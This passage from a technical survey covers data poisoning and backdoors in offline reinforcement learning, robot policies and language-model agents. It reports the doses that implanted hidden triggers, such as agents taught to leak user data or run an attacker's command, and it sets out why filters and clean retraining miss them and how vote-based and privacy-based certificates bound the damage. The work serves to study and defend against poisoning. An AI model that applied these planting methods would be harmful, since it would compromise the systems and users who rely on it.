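It isn't clear how many records this attacker changed. Zhou and colleagues also report poisoning 5% of the data with access to only 1%, which is possible only if the 5% is a share of the accessible data. If the same is true of the main test, about 100 altered records in a million would have caused the 70% loss. The 70% figure again comes from a single seed.

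A contributor who supplies a few drives usually can't edit anyone else's and may not know which manoeuvres the other drivers recorded. This makes it hard to erase a rare manoeuvre from the log. But if only one contributor drove on ice, that contributor controls all the evidence about driving on ice and can falsify it without knowing the rest of the log or the learning algorithm.

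## Hidden triggers: a share of the data or a fixed number of examples

Any contributor can create a backdoor by planting records that pair an invented cue, such as an unusual mark by the roadside, with the behaviour the attacker wants. Nobody else has recorded that situation, so the attacker has as much control over what the policy learns to do in it as the only contributor to drive on ice has over what it learns to do on ice.

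### Why clean records offer no resistance

Suppose that 50 of the 500,000 records in the driving log (0.01%) are planted and show a car accelerating towards a junction with the mark in view. If the learner treats each state separately, those 50 records are its only data on junctions with the mark, so the contamination share there is 100%.

A neural network is harder to fool because a junction with the mark looks much like one without it, and thousands of genuine records show drivers braking at junctions. The attacker therefore needs enough planted records for the network to learn that the mark matters, but none of the clean records contradict this. If the policy gives accelerating a probability of 0.1% at junctions, each planted record adds 6.9 to the log loss. Learning to accelerate when the mark is present removes nearly all of that loss without worsening the fit to any clean record. In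 the earlier level-crossing example, the policy could fit the false records only by fitting the genuine ones worse.

This also hides the backdoor from ordinary tests, in which the mark never appears.

### Doses that worked

In *BAFFLE*, an early test on offline reinforcement learning, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned a large share of the data. They altered 10% of the records in logs from three simulated robots and a driving simulator, then trained agents with nine algorithms. When the cue was visible for 20 steps in a row, about 5% of an episode, the average return fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. None of the algorithms was immune. Gong and colleagues chose 10% after finding that larger shares harmed the agents' normal performance, so the figure isn't a minimum.

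It takes less poisoned data to subvert a cloned policy. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tried to make a car in a driving game accelerate whenever a small mark appeared in the camera image. They added the mark to 5% of the records in which the demonstrator accelerated (2.31% of the log) and left every recorded action unchanged. The cloned policy then accelerated almost every time the mark appeared. When they repeated the experiment with ten training runs, it did so 96% of the time, compared with 31% without poisoning, and the average reward in normal driving was 839, compared with 841. Normal driving collapsed only when they marked every record of accelerating, presumably because the policy then had no examples of accelerating without the mark.

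The smallest dose was five of 500 demonstrations, which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. They attacked robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When a certain object was present, the robot was meant to ignore its instruction, pick up that object and put it somewhere the attacker had chosen.

| Policy | Dose | Runs | With the cue | Without the cue |
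|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine offline reinforcement learning algorithms, four simulated tasks (2022) | 10% of records | Averages over the algorithms for each task | Return 47–65% lower | Return 3.4% lower |
| Cloned policy in a driving game (2025) | 2.31% of records | 5 training runs, 10 drives each | Chosen action taken about 100% of the time | Reward close to normal |
| Robot vision-language-action model (2026) | 5 of 500 demonstrations (1%) | 500 episodes with the cue, 500 without | Attacker's task completed in 86.4% of episodes | Instructed task completed in 95.2% of episodes |

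Making a policy take one action is easier than making it complete a task, and it may do little harm. When Kalra and colleagues showed the cue at 100 randomly chosen steps of a drive, the average reward fell only from 833 to 795. It fell to −4,732 when they showed the cue at moments when the policy was confident about a different action.

In the robot result, the attacker controlled the training as well as the five demonstrations, and tailored the cue to the model. Two existing attacks that only mixed the planted demonstrations into the training data completed the attacker's task in just 8% and 15% of episodes. They still made the robot fail its instructed task in 94% and 87% of episodes with the cue, compared with 6% for a clean model. With the weaker attack, the robot nearly always approached the right object, but about half of all episodes failed between lifting it and letting it go. With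 ordinary training, five demonstrations were therefore enough to disrupt the robot but not to teach it a whole new task.

An attacker doesn't seem to need control over training to disrupt a policy. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered only the training data and used the robot arm's starting position as the trigger. They reported attack success rates above 90% on five models, counting any failure of the instructed task as a success.

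Huang and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm, with two planted demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials with the cue, and its intended tasks in 48 of 80 trials without it.

### Evidence for a fixed number

Researchers usually report the amount of corrupted data as a percentage. But if clean records contain no evidence about the trigger, adding more of them shouldn't cancel the effect of the planted examples, so the number of planted examples should matter more than their share of the data.

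Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To separate the effects of data and model size, they also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text.

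The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a cue. Models of every size learned to do this from 250 documents, but none did from 100. At the usual amount of data, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 after the cue meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

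They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model was trained on. When many of them were in the same training step, the model needed more in total, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

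Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a cue was present. They summarise the success rate with a fitted curve,

0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the whole dataset. According to this curve, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required share falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the number barely changes.

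The number of corrupted examples required depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when they changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

The pattern also seems specific to hidden triggers. In the earlier experiments on bad health advice, the correct answers could counteract the wrong ones because both dealt with the same kinds of question.

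### When the behaviour is harder to learn

Some backdoors need more than a few hundred documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents in the pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run the attacker's command on the user's machine. The researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once.

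They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack then succeeded on an average of 92.7% of prompts when the cue was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, and 10.5% when it was a rare string. With a different design of planted document at the same dose, the success rates were only 3.2% and 0.0%, respectively. The effect is therefore hard to predict from the dose without knowing the cue and what the documents contain.

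Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses mainly with the rare string. These are results from single training runs:

| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Planted documents | Share | Prompts where the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
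| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

For the largest model, 50,000 documents had almost no effect, although that is 200 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is only six prompts in 1,000. The drop from 20.0% may be exaggerated, because that was the highest result from three training runs at the largest dose, and the lowest was 3.8%.

Neither the number of corrupted documents nor their share of the data explains the success rates in the table. The three models trained with 50,000 corrupted documents had very different success rates, and the one with the largest share had the lowest. Model size may be part of the reason, since larger models were more vulnerable when the corpus and the number of corrupted documents were the same. Chance probably contributed too. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged only 4.0% over three runs with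 about ten times as many corrupted documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, compared with 20.8% in the table.

The results for the largest model can't show whether share or number matters, because the corpus stayed the same size and so both fell. A proper test would keep the model and the planted documents fixed, vary only the amount of clean text, and repeat each run several times. Souly and colleagues did this for gibberish, but Hu and colleagues did not for commands. The number needed for commands could still be nearly constant, but much larger than for gibberish. It is more than 250, as the attack failed in all five runs with that many documents, whichever cue they used.

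Two differences between the studies probably explain most of the gap. The first is the behaviour each attack aimed to produce. Souly and colleagues counted any gibberish as a success, and their models had to produce it while continuing ordinary text, much as in the planted documents. The agents had to reproduce a particular command in conversations unlike any of the planted documents.

The studies also differ in how much training came before the measurement. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor during and immediately after pretraining. Hu and colleagues measured theirs after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The last two stages changed little. At the 0.01% dose, the success rate was already only 0.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The models could not follow the conversation format before that stage, so it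 isn't clear whether it removed a backdoor or the documents had never implanted one.

### Poisoned traces for training agents

An attacker with access to the fine-tuning data needs far fewer examples. Developers often fine-tune agents on traces, which are records of another agent using websites or software tools. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) added poisoned traces that taught an agent to send a user's private information to the attacker when a cue appeared.

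In a customer-service test with about 4,000 training examples, the attack never succeeded with 40 poisoned examples, but its success rate jumped from 1% of tasks with 80 to 97% with 100 (2.5% of the data). In a web-browsing test with about 45,000 examples, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99%. The smallest effective numbers, 80 and 225, were about 2% and 0.5% of the data. The numbers are somewhat closer together than the shares, but the tasks differ too much for this to be good evidence about whether the share or the number matters.

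The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean traces. Larger models were no harder to attack. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded in 47% of tasks for a 3-billion-parameter model and in more than 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The type of cue mattered more than model size. In the browsing test, with 5% of the data poisoned, a cue made of natural-looking text worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked only 8% of the time.

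The attacker may not need access to the training data. Boisvert and colleagues placed hostile instructions in websites and tool outputs that a stronger agent read while collecting traces to train smaller agents. The stronger agent sometimes followed the instructions, and the resulting poisoned traces made up 5% of the customer-service data and 2.3% of the browsing data. After training, the smaller agents followed the same instructions in 100% of customer-service tasks and 92% of browsing tasks, up from 17% and 41% before.

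### What further training does to a backdoor

Clean data that never contains the cue does little to prevent a backdoor or to remove one later. Further training on that data can't directly correct the response to the cue. It can remove the backdoor only as a side effect, by changing parameters that the backdoor depends on.

In several experiments this happened only partly or not at all. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned agents on clean logs, and performance with the cue present changed by −0.9% to +8.1%. Boisvert and colleagues trained poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of customer-service tasks and 100% of browsing tasks. Gong and colleagues had poisoned half of the original data and Boisvert and colleagues a quarter, so these backdoors were probably stronger than ones implanted with the fewest poisoned examples that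 work.

Reinforcement learning did no better. Boisvert and colleagues started with a model whose training data was 5% poisoned and trained it on 200 clean tasks with a reward for completing them. Its task completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. For Huang and colleagues' robot backdoor, 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate from 86% to 73%, but the robot also became slightly worse at its normal tasks.

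Enough clean training can remove a backdoor, however. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in a smaller model. A defender would need to know what the backdoor does in order to choose such examples.

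Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a defender who doesn't know this. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known cue, then trains the model to stop responding to that cue, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor too.

Installing the second backdoor erased the original one in about 56% of 115 experiments, all with the same 8-billion-parameter model. In the rest, it redirected the original backdoor (19), weakened it (10) or left it intact (15). The paper gives these three figures without a unit, but they are probably percentages, since they and the 56% add up to 100. A redirected backdoor still responds to the original cue, but with the second backdoor's action, so someone who tested only for the original behaviour would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

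After the defender also removed the second backdoor, the original one succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Some models still recognised a cue but refused to act on it. An attacker can make installing another backdoor less effective as a defence by planting several at once. When a model already had two to four, installing another erased only 36% of the originals. These figures come from training designed to interfere with backdoors, so they don't show how often ordinary clean training would erase one.

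### Why robust estimators may miss a trigger

The robust estimators described earlier depend on bad records raising the loss or pulling an average away from the truth, but a backdoor may do neither noticeably. The following prediction is based on how the methods work, not on a measured result.

Suppose an attacker plants 250 records in the driving log, or 0.05%. The rule for median-of-means cloning allows batches of up to 666 records, which gives about 750 batches, and at least 500 of them contain no planted record. Two policies that differ only when the cue is present have equal losses on every batch without a planted record. The median difference in loss is therefore zero, and the method does not favor the policy that ignores the cue.

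The planted records would probably keep influencing training too. Roughly 28% of the batches would contain at least one, and each planted record adds only about 0.01 to its batch's average loss, even if the policy gives the planted action a probability of 0.1%. If batch losses normally differ by more than that, a batch with a planted record is about as likely as any other to be the median.

Trimming drops the records with the highest losses, so it can miss planted records that the policy fits well. In the attack by Kalra and colleagues, every recorded action was the demonstrator's own, so even a policy that has never learned the cue fits the planted records well. If the planted actions are false, their losses are high at first, and early trimming might remove them. But once the network has learned the cue, it fits them easily, and trimming is more likely to discard rare genuine records. Methods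 that give extra weight to high-reward actions could give more influence to planted records like those of Gong and colleagues, which had false high rewards.

Screening the data has not been reliable either. Gong and colleagues tried two detectors, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.34 across the four tasks. F1 combines the share of planted records a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Boisvert and colleagues tested four screening models on directly poisoned traces, and none caught more than 8% of them. The one that caught the most also flagged about half of the harmless customer-service traces.

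If the number of planted examples matters more than their share, a filter should be judged by how many it leaves in the data. In the browsing data poisoned through websites, the best screening model caught 69% of the 1,242 poisoned examples with no false alarms. That would still leave more than 370, well above the 225 that were enough for some effect.

Knowing which car produced each record could help more. If two of the 20 cars supplied all the planted records, a learner could train a separate policy on each car's data and choose actions by a vote among the policies. Eighteen of the policies would have been trained on data without the cue, and most of those would probably brake at a marked junction as they would at any other.

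## Certificates that a given number of poisoned records cannot matter

If the 20 cars' policies vote 18 to two for braking, changing the data from any seven cars can't reverse the result, because braking would still win by at least 11 votes to nine. Researchers call this kind of guarantee a certificate. It gives a number for one trained policy, unlike the worst-case bounds described earlier, which apply to whole classes of problems.

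### Counting votes

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical certificates for offline reinforcement learning. The method divides the trajectories in a log into groups, trains a policy on each group, and takes the action with the most votes at every step. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a group based only on its contents, so adding or removing one doesn't move any of the others. Such a change therefore affects only one policy and can change at most one vote at any step.

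If 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 to accelerate, braking leads by 20. At worst, each poisoned trajectory switches one vote from braking to accelerating, which reduces the lead by two. Braking still wins by 26 to 24 after nine switches, and a tenth ties the vote. Wu and colleagues break ties by ranking the actions in advance, so the certificate covers ten poisoned trajectories if braking ranks higher and nine if accelerating does. In general, it covers half the lead, rounded down, with one vote first subtracted from the lead if the rival action wins ties.

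Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because it removes the old one from one group and may add the new one to another. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers only four replacements.

The guarantee also holds if the log was poisoned before the learner received it. If the vote is 35 to 15 and an adversary has made at most nine changes, a vote among policies trained on the original log would have chosen the same action.

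With 50 policies, a certificate can cover at most 25 changes, even if the vote is unanimous. In the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, the certificates covered an average of about 17 and two trajectories per step, respectively. Wu and colleagues report the largest number covered at any step as a proportion of the log, which was 0.0002 of 121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 0.0001 of 209,049 for Breakout. The averages are about 0.00014 and 0.00001 of those logs.

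These proportions shrink as the log grows unless the number of policies grows too. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough to implant a backdoor. A certificate that covers that many would require at least 500 separately trained models.

Using more policies leaves less data for each. Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes over several recent steps, which can widen a narrow lead. In one of their examples, six policies split three to three on the current step, so a single change can alter the action. Over the last seven steps, the same policies cast 36 votes for one action and six for the other, and the result survives two changes. But this makes the policy slow to change its action. With 50 policies trained by DQN, a standard method for learning Q-values, the average returns without poisoning were:

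| Task | One policy trained on the whole log | Vote at each step | Vote over four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 |
| Highway (simulated driving) | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 |

Voting at each step lowered the return slightly in Freeway and by no measurable amount in Highway. The loss in Breakout is uncertain, because the single policy's returns had a standard deviation of 117 over 20 runs. Voting over four steps more than halved the return in Highway, where the car has to react quickly to traffic.

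### From one step to a whole episode

A certificate for one step doesn't bound how much an attack can reduce the return, since a single changed action may lead to a crash or make no difference. Wu and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the return of a whole episode by searching through the courses it could take. They assume a deterministic environment, in which the episode always starts in the same state and an action in a given state always has the same result.

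Suppose three changes cannot alter the result of the narrowest vote in a drive, but four can. With up to three poisoned trajectories, the policy takes the same actions, so it passes through the same states and earns the same return. With four, it might accelerate instead of braking at the step with the narrowest vote. The search simulates that alternative, counts the votes in the new states it leads to, and branches again wherever four changes could alter the action. The lowest return on any branch is the lower bound on the policy's return with four poisoned trajectories. The search then moves on to the next number of changes that makes a new action possible.

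When there are more than two actions, the search has to work out which ones an attacker could bring about. Suppose that ten of 20 policies vote to brake, nine to coast and one to accelerate, that accelerating loses ties, and that the attacker can change five votes. Accelerating can then get at most six votes, so it can win only if braking and coasting each fall to five or fewer. That would take nine changes, so the search can ignore accelerating. Comparing accelerating with braking alone would not rule it out, because five changes could put accelerating ahead of braking by six votes to five.

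In a random environment, the same action can lead to many different next states. Even if poisoning changes no votes in one test drive, the next drive may pass through states where nobody has counted the votes. A complete search would have to follow every possible next state as well as every possible action. Wu and colleagues suggest sampling the next states instead, which would give a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

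The number of branches can grow exponentially even in a deterministic environment. Wu and colleagues therefore limited the search to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout, where the unpoisoned policies earned returns of only 4 and 2. In Highway, they could search the full 30-step episode.

### Limiting the influence of every record

The multi-level certified defence of Liu and colleagues (2025) avoids this search by using differential privacy, a technique developed to stop a published result from revealing whether a particular person's data contributed to it. At each training step, the defence limits the size of the update that any one record can cause, then adds random noise. To protect against changes to whole trajectories, it limits each trajectory's update instead.

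The noise makes training random, so the same log can produce many different policies. Differential privacy limits how much a change to the log can alter their probabilities. If two logs differ by at most r changes, then for any set S of possible policies,

P(S | first log) ≤ e^(ε′) · P(S | second log) + δ.

Here ε′ is the privacy parameter, written with a prime to distinguish it from the contamination share ε, and δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. Both depend on r, and a smaller ε′ means that the changes have less influence. If every return lies between 0 and b, the expected return after poisoning is at least

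e^(−ε′) · (J − bδ),

where J is the expected return without poisoning, averaged over the randomness of both the training and the environment.

For example, suppose the largest possible return b is 100, J is 80, and δ is 0.001. If 50 poisoned drives give an ε′ of 0.5, the floor is 0.607 × (80 − 0.1), or about 48. In the simplest form of differential privacy, ε′ is proportional to the number of changes, so 100 poisoned drives would give an ε′ of 1 and a floor of about 29. This floor falls gradually from the first poisoned trajectory, whereas a vote guarantees that nothing changes up to some number of them.

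J has to be estimated, so Liu and colleagues train 50 policies and run each one ten times. For 99.9% confidence, they then subtract about 8.7% of b from the average return. In the example, this lowers the estimate of J from 80 to about 71 and the floor from 48 to 43. The formula for this margin assumes 500 independent runs, but the ten runs of each policy share the same training, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

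Because the floor concerns only the average return, the method also works in random environments and with continuous actions. If the log is already poisoned, the same inequality limits how much better the policy could have been without the poisoning. For example, if the measured return is 40 with the same ε′ and δ, training on the original log would have given an expected return of at most about 66.

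Differential privacy can also certify single actions. Suppose 90% of the noisy policies vote to brake and 10% vote to accelerate. Ignoring δ and sampling error, poisoning can shrink the first share by at most a factor of e^(ε′) and increase the second by at most the same factor. Braking is therefore guaranteed to keep its lead if ε′ is below about 1.1.

### What the 7% refers to

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, performance falls by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work. The 7% figure counts whole trajectories in Freeway, where the certificate covers 7.17% of the log, or about 70 of 976 trajectories. In Breakout, it covers 2.05%, or about 75 of 3,648.

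The share would be much smaller if the attacker altered individual records. For the same guaranteed return, Liu and colleagues' certificates covered about ten times as many altered records as altered trajectories. If that ratio holds here, the Freeway certificate would cover about 700 of the log's two million records, or 0.035%.

Comparing percentages with COPA also exaggerates the improvement. In a log of 976 trajectories, 0.008% is less than a tenth of a trajectory, so that figure must come from the much larger log that Wu and colleagues used, where it is about ten trajectories. The number of poisoned trajectories covered in Freeway therefore rose from about ten to about 70, or sevenfold, while the percentage rose about 900-fold. In Breakout, the number rose from about 16 to 75. These numbers aren't fully comparable either, because COPA's certificates cover only shortened episodes.

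The text doesn't give the noise level behind the 7.17%, so the exact cost in clean return is unclear. Liu and colleagues tested three noise levels in each game, with the standard deviation of the noise set at 1, 2 or 3 times the limit on each update in Freeway and 1, 1.5 or 2 times in Breakout. They used DQN and C51, a related method that estimates the whole distribution of returns. The average returns without poisoning were:

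| Game and algorithm | No noise | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 | 320.8 | 268.4 | 325.7 |
| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 | 270.4 | 102.7 | 330.1 |

In Freeway, noise therefore reduced the return by 16% to 20% with DQN and by 24% to 29% with C51. The guaranteed minimum is 50% of this already reduced return. With DQN and high noise, the policy's return was 16.0, so the guaranteed minimum is 8.0, or 40% of the return without noise.

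The gain over COPA in certifying single actions also depended on the game. With DQN and medium noise, where the two methods had similar clean returns, Liu and colleagues' method certified actions in Freeway against an average of 58.7 poisoned trajectories per step, compared with 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the averages were 7.6 and 6.6.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for an action guarantees that a limited number of changes to the training data can't alter it, but not that the action is right. If most genuine drivers accelerate at a level crossing, all 50 policies may vote to accelerate, giving that action the strongest possible certificate. Voting can also lose rare skills, as the median method can. If only ten of the 1,000 drives include ice, at least 40 of the 50 policies were trained without any.

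A certificate's protection also depends on whether it counts trajectories or cars. A certificate for nine poisoned trajectories doesn't cover even one attacker-controlled car that supplies 50 drives, unless the learner trains one policy per car.

Both kinds of return floor apply only to the test environment. If a backdoor's cue never appears there, the floor doesn't bound the policy's return when the cue appears elsewhere. A vote is more useful in this case because the car can count the votes at every step while driving. A narrow lead at a junction with an unfamiliar mark would be a reason to slow down or hand over control. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors directly, using measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

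Checking votes while driving adds computing time. In the version of COPA that chooses how many recent steps to count, a 1,000-step episode of Freeway took 79 seconds with 50 policies, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

Wu and colleagues also warn that their guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker can modify the training algorithm or change more trajectories than the certificate covers, so the operator still has to judge whether the certified number is large enough.

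### Why slightly more poison may still fail

A certified number is a lower limit on what an attack needs, and the true requirement may be much higher. COPA assumes that one poisoned trajectory can completely change the policy trained on its group. This would be unusual in Freeway, where a group had about 2,400 trajectories. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some learning algorithm, one change more than the certified number can alter the action. Their example algorithm memorises the records and copies the nearest one with the highest reward, and the attacker plants a record with an infinite reward. The proof doesn't show that an attack of this size would work on DQN.

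The search over whole episodes is also conservative because it lets the attacker change whichever votes would do the most damage at each step. A real attacker with four poisoned trajectories controls at most the same four policies throughout the episode.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, measured how much robustness is missed by the usual assumption that one false label is enough to change a voter's answer. They calculated how many false labels it would take to change each voter's answer, then found the fewest an attacker would need to win the vote. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, ten voters analysed this way could be certified to withstand a median of up to 26.5% more false labels than 1,000 voters under the usual assumption. Under that assumption, ten voters could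 never be certified to withstand more than five false labels.

These results are for image classifiers, and the attacker can change only labels. For behaviour cloning with a fixed set of actions, that would correspond to falsifying recorded actions but not states. The exact calculation also applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes an exact method for ordinary training, without voting or added noise. This method may not scale, since Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier method based on similar optimisation was practical only for a few hundred training examples.

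Certificates based on differential privacy can be just as cautious. The average of 58.7 trajectories for Freeway comes from Rényi differential privacy, a variant that tracks more closely how privacy loss builds up over training. With the standard definition given above, the average was 0.7 for the same algorithm and noise level. The training was equally hard to attack in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the privacy analysis.

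Liu and colleagues also attacked their own policies on HalfCheetah, the simulated robot, where noise had reduced the clean return from 96.5 to 87.0. They either replaced the rewards in some trajectories with random numbers or reversed their signs:

| Trajectories poisoned | Certified floor | Return with random rewards | Return with reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
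| 20% | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The policies did much better than the certificates guaranteed, but the attacks were simple. An attack designed for this training method might bring performance closer to the guaranteed minimum.

Voting certificates also extend to language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) trains separate models on parts of a fine-tuning dataset and has them vote on each token. Text is a deterministic environment in COPA's sense, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. But if an attacker changes an early token, the certificates for later tokens no longer apply, because they were calculated for the original text.

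Many changes to a text are harmless, such as writing "now brake" instead of "brake now". Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish between guaranteeing that no token changes and guaranteeing that the model won't produce a particular harmful output. They could give the second guarantee for an agent's calls to software tools when up to 0.5% of the dataset was modified. For models trained on human preferences, they could guarantee that the first eight tokens wouldn't change. Their certificates were stronger for supervised fine-tuning than for direct preference optimisation.

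In tests with real backdoor attacks, voting reduced their success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that several models have to run for every answer. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantees.

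## Whether staying close to the data protects a policy or exposes it

Voting and added noise limit how much a few records can change a policy, whereas conservatism limits how far the policy can depart from the log as a whole. Researchers developed conservatism to deal with gaps in the log, not false records. When some records are false, it can still make the policy hard to mislead by keeping it close to good behaviour, but if the policy stays close to planted behaviour instead, it does what the attacker wanted.

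Some conservative algorithms keep the policy's actions close to the logged ones. Others, called pessimistic, lower uncertain value estimates and let the policy take whichever action still has the highest estimate. How well each approach works depends on which part of the log is corrupt.

### When every reward is wrong

Staying within the log can make the recorded rewards almost irrelevant. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a range of standard logs with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC still learned policies that often beat both the logged behaviour and a cloned policy. Some beat the policy ATAC learned from the true rewards. The policies also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the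 false rewards encouraged that.

They explain this with a small grid world, where an agent gains 1 for reaching a key and loses 1 for touching lava. In the log, trajectories that touched lava stopped there, and the others ran until the time limit. An agent can stay at the key indefinitely, so a trajectory that reaches it never runs out of data. Trajectories that don't reach the key do run out, and the learner assumes the worst about what comes next.

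Suppose the learner plans 100 steps ahead and counts −1 for every step without data. One recorded route touches lava at step 10, another wanders until the time limit at step 50, and a third reaches the key. The routes are worth −90, −50 and 0 if all rewards are set to zero, and −89, −50 and −1 if the rewards are negated, so the route to the key has the highest value in both cases. In the experiment, the pessimistic learner reached the key with all three kinds of false reward, while the cloned policy failed.

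Li and colleagues call this incentive to remain where there are data a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the constrained problem of collecting as much recorded reward as possible without leaving the states and actions in the log. How good the resulting policy is depends on what they call the log's positive bias. The bias is 1/b if every policy that solves the constrained problem, for any of the false rewards under consideration, falls short of the best true return by at most b. The learner then falls short by at most b plus a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. The theorem assumes that the log includes every state and action the best policy would visit.

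Ordinary ways of collecting data often create such a bias. For example, recording stops when a robot falls, so longer trajectories tend to be better. A log from a perfect expert has the strongest possible bias, because a policy can stay within the data only by acting as the expert did.

A few bad actions can remove this positive bias. If the drivers in a log swerve in 1% of their steps, and the log also shows what happens after each swerve, a policy that swerves constantly may never leave the data. Negated rewards could then make constant swerving look like the best policy. A cloned policy would swerve only 1% of the time. Li and colleagues say imitation can work on this kind of log even though the positive bias is missing.

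Their experiments, which trained about 16,000 agents, included many failures. The "medium-replay" logs for Hopper and Walker2d combine the behaviour of many policies, so they show several ways to survive, not all of them good. Policies trained on these logs with false rewards generally did worse than those trained with true ones. In the HalfCheetah logs, every trajectory lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, so length doesn't indicate quality. Policies trained there on false rewards usually did no better than cloning. In one HalfCheetah log, where trajectory scores ranged from 0 to nearly 100, performance fell further the more the rewards differed from the true ones.

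Robustness to false rewards also depended on the algorithm. ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic, were the most robust, and IQL was more robust than CQL. Li and colleagues describe CQL as failing almost completely on Walker2d, though they also report expert-level results for every algorithm on the log of expert Walker2d behaviour. On 15 robot-arm tasks, where 100 of every 110 trajectories came from a deliberately noisy controller, ATAC and PSPI trained with false rewards generally did at least as well as cloning.

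### Rewards chosen to mislead

The survival instinct also makes a learner predictable. An attacker who knows only that the learner is pessimistic can expect it to find nearly the best policy the log supports, judged by the recorded rewards. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this to attack learners whose algorithm they don't know. Their attack raises the rewards of actions that resemble those of a bad policy the log supports, and lowers the rewards of actions that resemble those of good policies.

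The damage such an attack can do depends on the worst policy the log supports. If the true returns of the supported policies range from 20 to 100, rewards that reverse their order will produce a policy that earns about 20. If the returns range from 90 to 100, no false rewards can push a sufficiently pessimistic learner much below 90. A log with a strong positive bias resembles the second case.

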